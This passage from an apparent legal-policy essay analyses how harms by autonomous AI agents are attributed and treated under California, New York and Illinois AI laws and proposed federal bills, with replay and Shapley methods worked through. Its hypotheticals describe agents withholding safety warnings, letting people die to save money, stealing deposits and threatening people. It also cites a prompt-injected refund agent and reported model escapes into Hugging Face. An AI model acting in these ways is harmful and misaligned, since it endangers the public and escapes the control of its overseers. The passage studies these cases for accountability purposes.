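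*POIROT* (2026) notes that each of the 121 Who&When cases it uses has a single responsible agent. A court that insisted on finding one model responsible for each incident would be making the same assumption. The experts' disagreement suggests that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and a developer will prefer one in which somebody else's model is at fault.

### Replaying the incident

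Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a completed record isn't enough to distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They recommend counterfactual replay, which means restoring an earlier state, changing one thing and continuing from there. The reruns that test a single model's motive use the same method.

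*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can have the model decide again, force a different action, alter a tool's result, edit what the model has read, or substitute another model for the rest of the run. Since a model may choose differently each time, the software repeats each change and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

Shah's example is a customer service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, and then issues it. The decision has already been made by the time the agent issues the refund, even though that last step looks like the obvious cause. Shah identifies the cause as the last step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. The method found the planted causes in two simple artificial models, which is much weaker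 evidence than finding the causes of real incidents.

Replay requires records of the exact instructions, messages and tool descriptions each model received, the results its tools returned, and the state of any files and databases. The system in *CausalFlow* (2026) also logs which steps depend on which earlier ones and reruns everything after a change. When several models work together, every log entry should identify the running copy, the model's version and developer, and whoever gave it the task. Otherwise, investigators might not learn that a router had switched models, or which of two copies had read a warning.

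A replay can be misleading if the snapshot it starts from leaves out even a small detail. In one experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 test situations in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations when failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. The snapshots hadn't saved the program's place in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed the differences. An investigator who compared the replays only with each other would have wrongly concluded that they were accurate. Still, the final outcomes never changed, and no AI model took part, so the effect on a real investigation is unknown.

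Models that run on a company's servers are also harder to replay exactly. Shah notes that their output can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. In the water company's case, a full replay would require Alder and Birch to keep the old versions of their models available and the water company to share its logs. Neither developer could run one alone in the few days it has to report.

### Testing the water company's three models

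Suppose the investigators get everything they need. They replay the night 100 times without changes, and poisoned water reaches the town in 95 of the runs. They then test each model in two ways. In the removal test, they leave out the model's messages and commands. In the replacement test, they give its job and information to a comparable model from another company.

| Model | Developer | Runs with poisoned water after removal | Runs with poisoned water after replacement |
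|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Alder | 96 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Planner | Alder | 0 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Controller | Birch | 0 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The analyst's fault was that it didn't warn anyone about the poison, so investigators should compare it with an analyst that did. The replacement usually mentions the poison, and the planner then chooses another well. Simply removing the analyst can make it look blameless, because the planner takes a missing report to mean the well is safe and still chooses the poisoned one.

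Under replacement, the planner and the controller look ordinary, since comparable models would usually have done the same. That is a good reason not to call either model defective, but it doesn't show that they contributed nothing. A getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if somebody else would have driven. When a model has acted, removal is closer to the legal idea of causing a harm, while replacement better shows whether its developer could have built a safer model.

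All three models therefore contributed, and both developers are connected to the deaths. But neither test shows whether the analyst expected the planner to use the east well. If the analyst did expect this and knowingly kept quiet, the deaths could count as murder. If it didn't, they probably don't count under the clause.

Removal gives the wrong answer when either of two models would have caused the harm alone. Suppose instead that the planner and the controller both know about the poison. The planner starts an automatic pump at the east well, and the controller separately opens an old pipe from the same well. Each sends enough poison to kill the same 60 people. If investigators remove either model alone, the 60 people still die, so each developer could argue that its model made no difference.

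Courts have rejected similar arguments for at least a century. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railroad's engine may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railroad was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have caused it. The words "materially contribute" in SB 53 support the same result. A human who did what either model did would be guilty of murder, so the harm should count for both Alder and Birch.

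The timing could change this. If the planner's water had killed all 60 people before the controller's water arrived, the controller would not have contributed to any deaths. A human in its place would be guilty of attempted murder, which SB 53 doesn't list.

Shah's tool also includes a method from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing responsibility between combined causes. Adapted to this case, it would start with careful substitutes in both roles, put the real models back in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the chance of deaths:

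- If either model is enough, whichever goes back first raises the chance from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half the orders, so each gets ½.
- If the deaths require both models, the first adds nothing and the second raises the chance from 0 to 1. Each again gets ½.

Removing one model at a time would give each model an effect of 0 in the first case, for a total of 0, and 1 in the second, for a total of 2. The Shapley shares correctly add up to 1 in both. In Shah's test of a failure that required two bad steps, the method gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

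SB 53 doesn't divide deaths among developers. If Alder and Birch each materially contributed to the same 60 deaths, each is over the threshold of 50. But suppose the planner's pump had killed 30 people and the controller's pipe had killed 30 others. Each developer would have contributed to only 30 deaths. Unless a court also read "a frontier developer" as plural, neither company would be over the threshold, even though the incident killed 60 people.

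## What follows when a harm counts

If officials decide that the 60 deaths from the poisoned well count under SB 53 and that Alder's model contributed to them, Alder must report the deaths to the state. The deaths alone don't mean that Alder broke the Act, and the victims' families receive no compensation under it. Under other bills with a similar definition, the same decision could protect Alder from the families' lawsuits or help the federal government shut its model down. Whether a broad reading benefits a developer therefore depends on the law.

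### Duties under the three state laws

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

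New York and Illinois have similar duties, with some differences in timing and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
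| Maximum penalty for a violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in California and Illinois must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The two states' reporting deadlines also run from different events. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it has worked out whether its model's conduct would be murder, which might take months of reruns. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is a better rule for the autonomous-conduct clause, because a company can reasonably believe that a killing was deliberate long before it can prove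 it. Both states let developers amend their reports later.

SB 53 must also be construed "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favors a broad reading in doubtful cases, such as whether deleting a bank's records with a valid password is a cyberattack. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and the developers covered, but it doesn't have to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk. Nobody has a duty to check regularly whether that definition's crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) are still the right ones.

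The penalties are small for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty sections in California and Illinois apply only to large developers.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Illinois's audits may help, because the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the framework requirements. But the audit mainly tests whether the company met its planning and disclosure duties, so an auditor might miss a single unreported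 killing.

Whistleblowers benefit from a broad definition. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that an agent threatens people in tests doesn't have to prove the threats are extortion before warning the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's law also protects whistleblowers but New York's does not.

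### Reporting a harm as foreseeable

Only a foreseeable risk can count as catastrophic, so a developer that reports a disaster as the result of a catastrophic risk implies that somebody could have foreseen it. It is hard to say how specific that person's prediction would have to be.

It makes more sense to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable than whether someone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Courts often take this approach in negligence cases, and almost no disaster would be reportable under the stricter test. The developer of the utility's agent could have predicted that an agent in charge of a power supply might knowingly let people die to save money, even if the developer could hardly have predicted that it would cut off twelve care homes to end the residents' lifetime payments.

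That overlap with negligence gives developers a reason not to report. Families suing over the deaths would normally have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the company's own report might help them do so. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but this doesn't necessarily keep them out of a lawsuit. A report could also raise doubts about an earlier published assessment that called the risk negligible. The Act excuses inaccurate statements only if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

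A cautious developer could report the deaths while denying that they met the definition. SB 53 doesn't penalize a company for reporting too much, as long as the report isn't misleading. Legislators could also remove the word "foreseeable" from the reporting rule and keep it for planning. A company can't plan for a danger nobody could foresee, but officials have especially strong reason to want to hear about one after it happens.

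### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have used a similar clause to limit lawsuits. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model.

Critical harms under SB 3444 had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. They included harms from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention, if a human doing the same would have committed a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or negligence". SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had required at least gross negligence. SB 3444 also included crimes of ordinary carelessness, which extended developers' immunity to more harms.

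Suppose the agent that runs the delivery trucks never opens the road-closure notice, and the trucks kill 120 people at the street festival. Under SB 53, its developer has a reason to call the deaths an accident, because it then wouldn't have to report them under the autonomous-conduct clause. Under SB 3444, the developer would want the deaths to count as a crime. It could point out that some states punish drivers who kill through ordinary carelessness, and that the bill didn't limit the test to Illinois crimes. The victims' families would have to argue that the conduct wasn't criminal, perhaps because a model can't be negligent.

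The casualty threshold could also have made the developer harder to sue when more people died. If the trucks had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the families could have sued the developer in the usual way. With 120 deaths, they might have had no claim.

The developer would have kept the protection even if it had been grossly negligent. The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer could redact trade secrets from its documents, and it could skip the documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Read literally, the bill required the developer to follow its protocol only until release, although many failures of supervision happen afterwards.

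OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The best argument for a liability shield is that lawsuits over one disaster could bankrupt a careful company, and that the promise of protection would encourage companies to publish their safety plans. But a shield without compensation makes victims bear the loss. US law also limits what nuclear operators pay after an accident, but it requires insurance and industry payments to compensate victims, whereas SB 3444 had no compensation fund.

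SB 315, which Illinois did enact in 2026, contains no liability shield. It preserves people's existing rights to sue but doesn't let them sue over violations of the Act itself.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. If a company is sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used, the law bars the company from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

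In the refrigerated warehouse example, the agent's honest mistake doesn't count under SB 53. But if the owners of the spoiled goods sue in California, neither the logistics company nor the model's developer can escape liability by arguing that the agent made the decision by itself. The owners still have to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ordinary basis for liability.

AB 316 and the autonomous-conduct clause are easy to confuse because both concern AI acting without human direction. Under the clause, the lack of oversight helps classify a harm as one that companies must plan for and report. AB 316 prevents a company from using the AI's autonomy as a defense when a court decides who should pay. It applies to a $500 loss as well as a $1 billion one, whether or not the same conduct by a human would have been a crime.

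A harm that counts under SB 53 doesn't automatically make anyone liable in a lawsuit. If an unsupervised model kills 60 people in a way that would be murder if a human did it, the families still have to show why the developer or user is legally responsible. AB 316 makes that somewhat easier by removing one defense, but it doesn't relieve the families of having to prove responsibility.

### Federal emergency orders

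SB 53 and SB 315 let state officials seek penalties but don't let them order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the federal government that power. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, partly to avoid rules that vary by state.

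The July text from the U.S. House uses the same four crimes as the state laws. It would allow the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one, even if nobody has died or lost money yet.

Suppose testers find that a model left alone with a simulated payment system often moves customers' deposits into accounts it controls. A bank is about to use the model on real accounts worth far more than $1 billion. Under the July text, the process could work like this:

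1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must make a decision within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. Before then, the secretary can replace it with a final order, supported by written findings.
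4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it after making new findings.

The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or contrary to law. The judges would probably decide for themselves what "theft" means, but would give the secretary more leeway in judging what the model was likely to do.

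A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Nobody could be convicted under the autonomous-conduct clause itself, but anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, even if the order was based on a crime that no human had committed.

A broad reading would expose developers to more of these orders, but it could also help them, because the government would have to follow the emergency procedure's rules on findings, time limits and hearings more often. That procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

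The same definition would protect the evaluators that the largest developers must hire. Victims of a catastrophic risk could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. If an evaluator deliberately ignored signs that an agent would steal, and the agent then took $1.2 billion from a bank's customers without injuring anyone, the customers couldn't sue the evaluator. This immunity wouldn't apply if the loss came from an innocent payment error outside the definition.

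The definition would also affect the evaluations themselves. Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. They would count the chance of a billion-dollar theft in that comparison, but might leave out the chance of an equally expensive honest mistake.

### Arguments over the federal bills

One criticism of the July version is that the government would hear about small incidents but could act only on large dangers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including a loss of control, require no harm. But an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The criticism is fair for a minor escape by a weak model, but an escape by a powerful model could itself be evidence of such a risk, and the secretary doesn't have to wait for damage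 before acting. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The July text would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers, such as reporting incidents and disclosing or auditing catastrophic risks. Supporters argue that developers need one clear set of rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators in a coalition letter to let states go further than Congress and to require the government to set binding safety standards. AB 316 would probably survive the July text, because it limits a defense in lawsuits without requiring developers to disclose, audit or report anything.

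Anthropic (2026) recommended in June that legislators define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It also circulated a different draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public.

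Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, because the draft set no standards for them. The draft would also have overridden the three state laws and stopped state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

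The argument for involving a court before an order takes effect is reasonable. If the definition resembles SB 53's, officials could shut down a company's main product because they predict it will commit something like assault, a crime whose meaning varies from state to state. An independent judge would limit their ability to apply the definition too broadly. But a court case takes time, and an agent can empty a bank's accounts in minutes. The July bill's short provisional order, followed by a hearing, seems better suited to an urgent danger, provided the hearing is serious.

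By December, the debate had moved toward stricter federal rules that leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under that kind of system, a definition of catastrophe could affect every release, not just emergencies.

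The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", whereas SB 53 doesn't forbid running an agent unsupervised.

The same draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this liability rule ambitious. Victims could recover their losses without showing that a human would have committed a crime, so the rule wouldn't need a human-substitution test. Depending on how Congress defined "unintended", the rule could cover the spoiled food in the warehouses as well as a theft. The secretary of commerce could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the draft became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.
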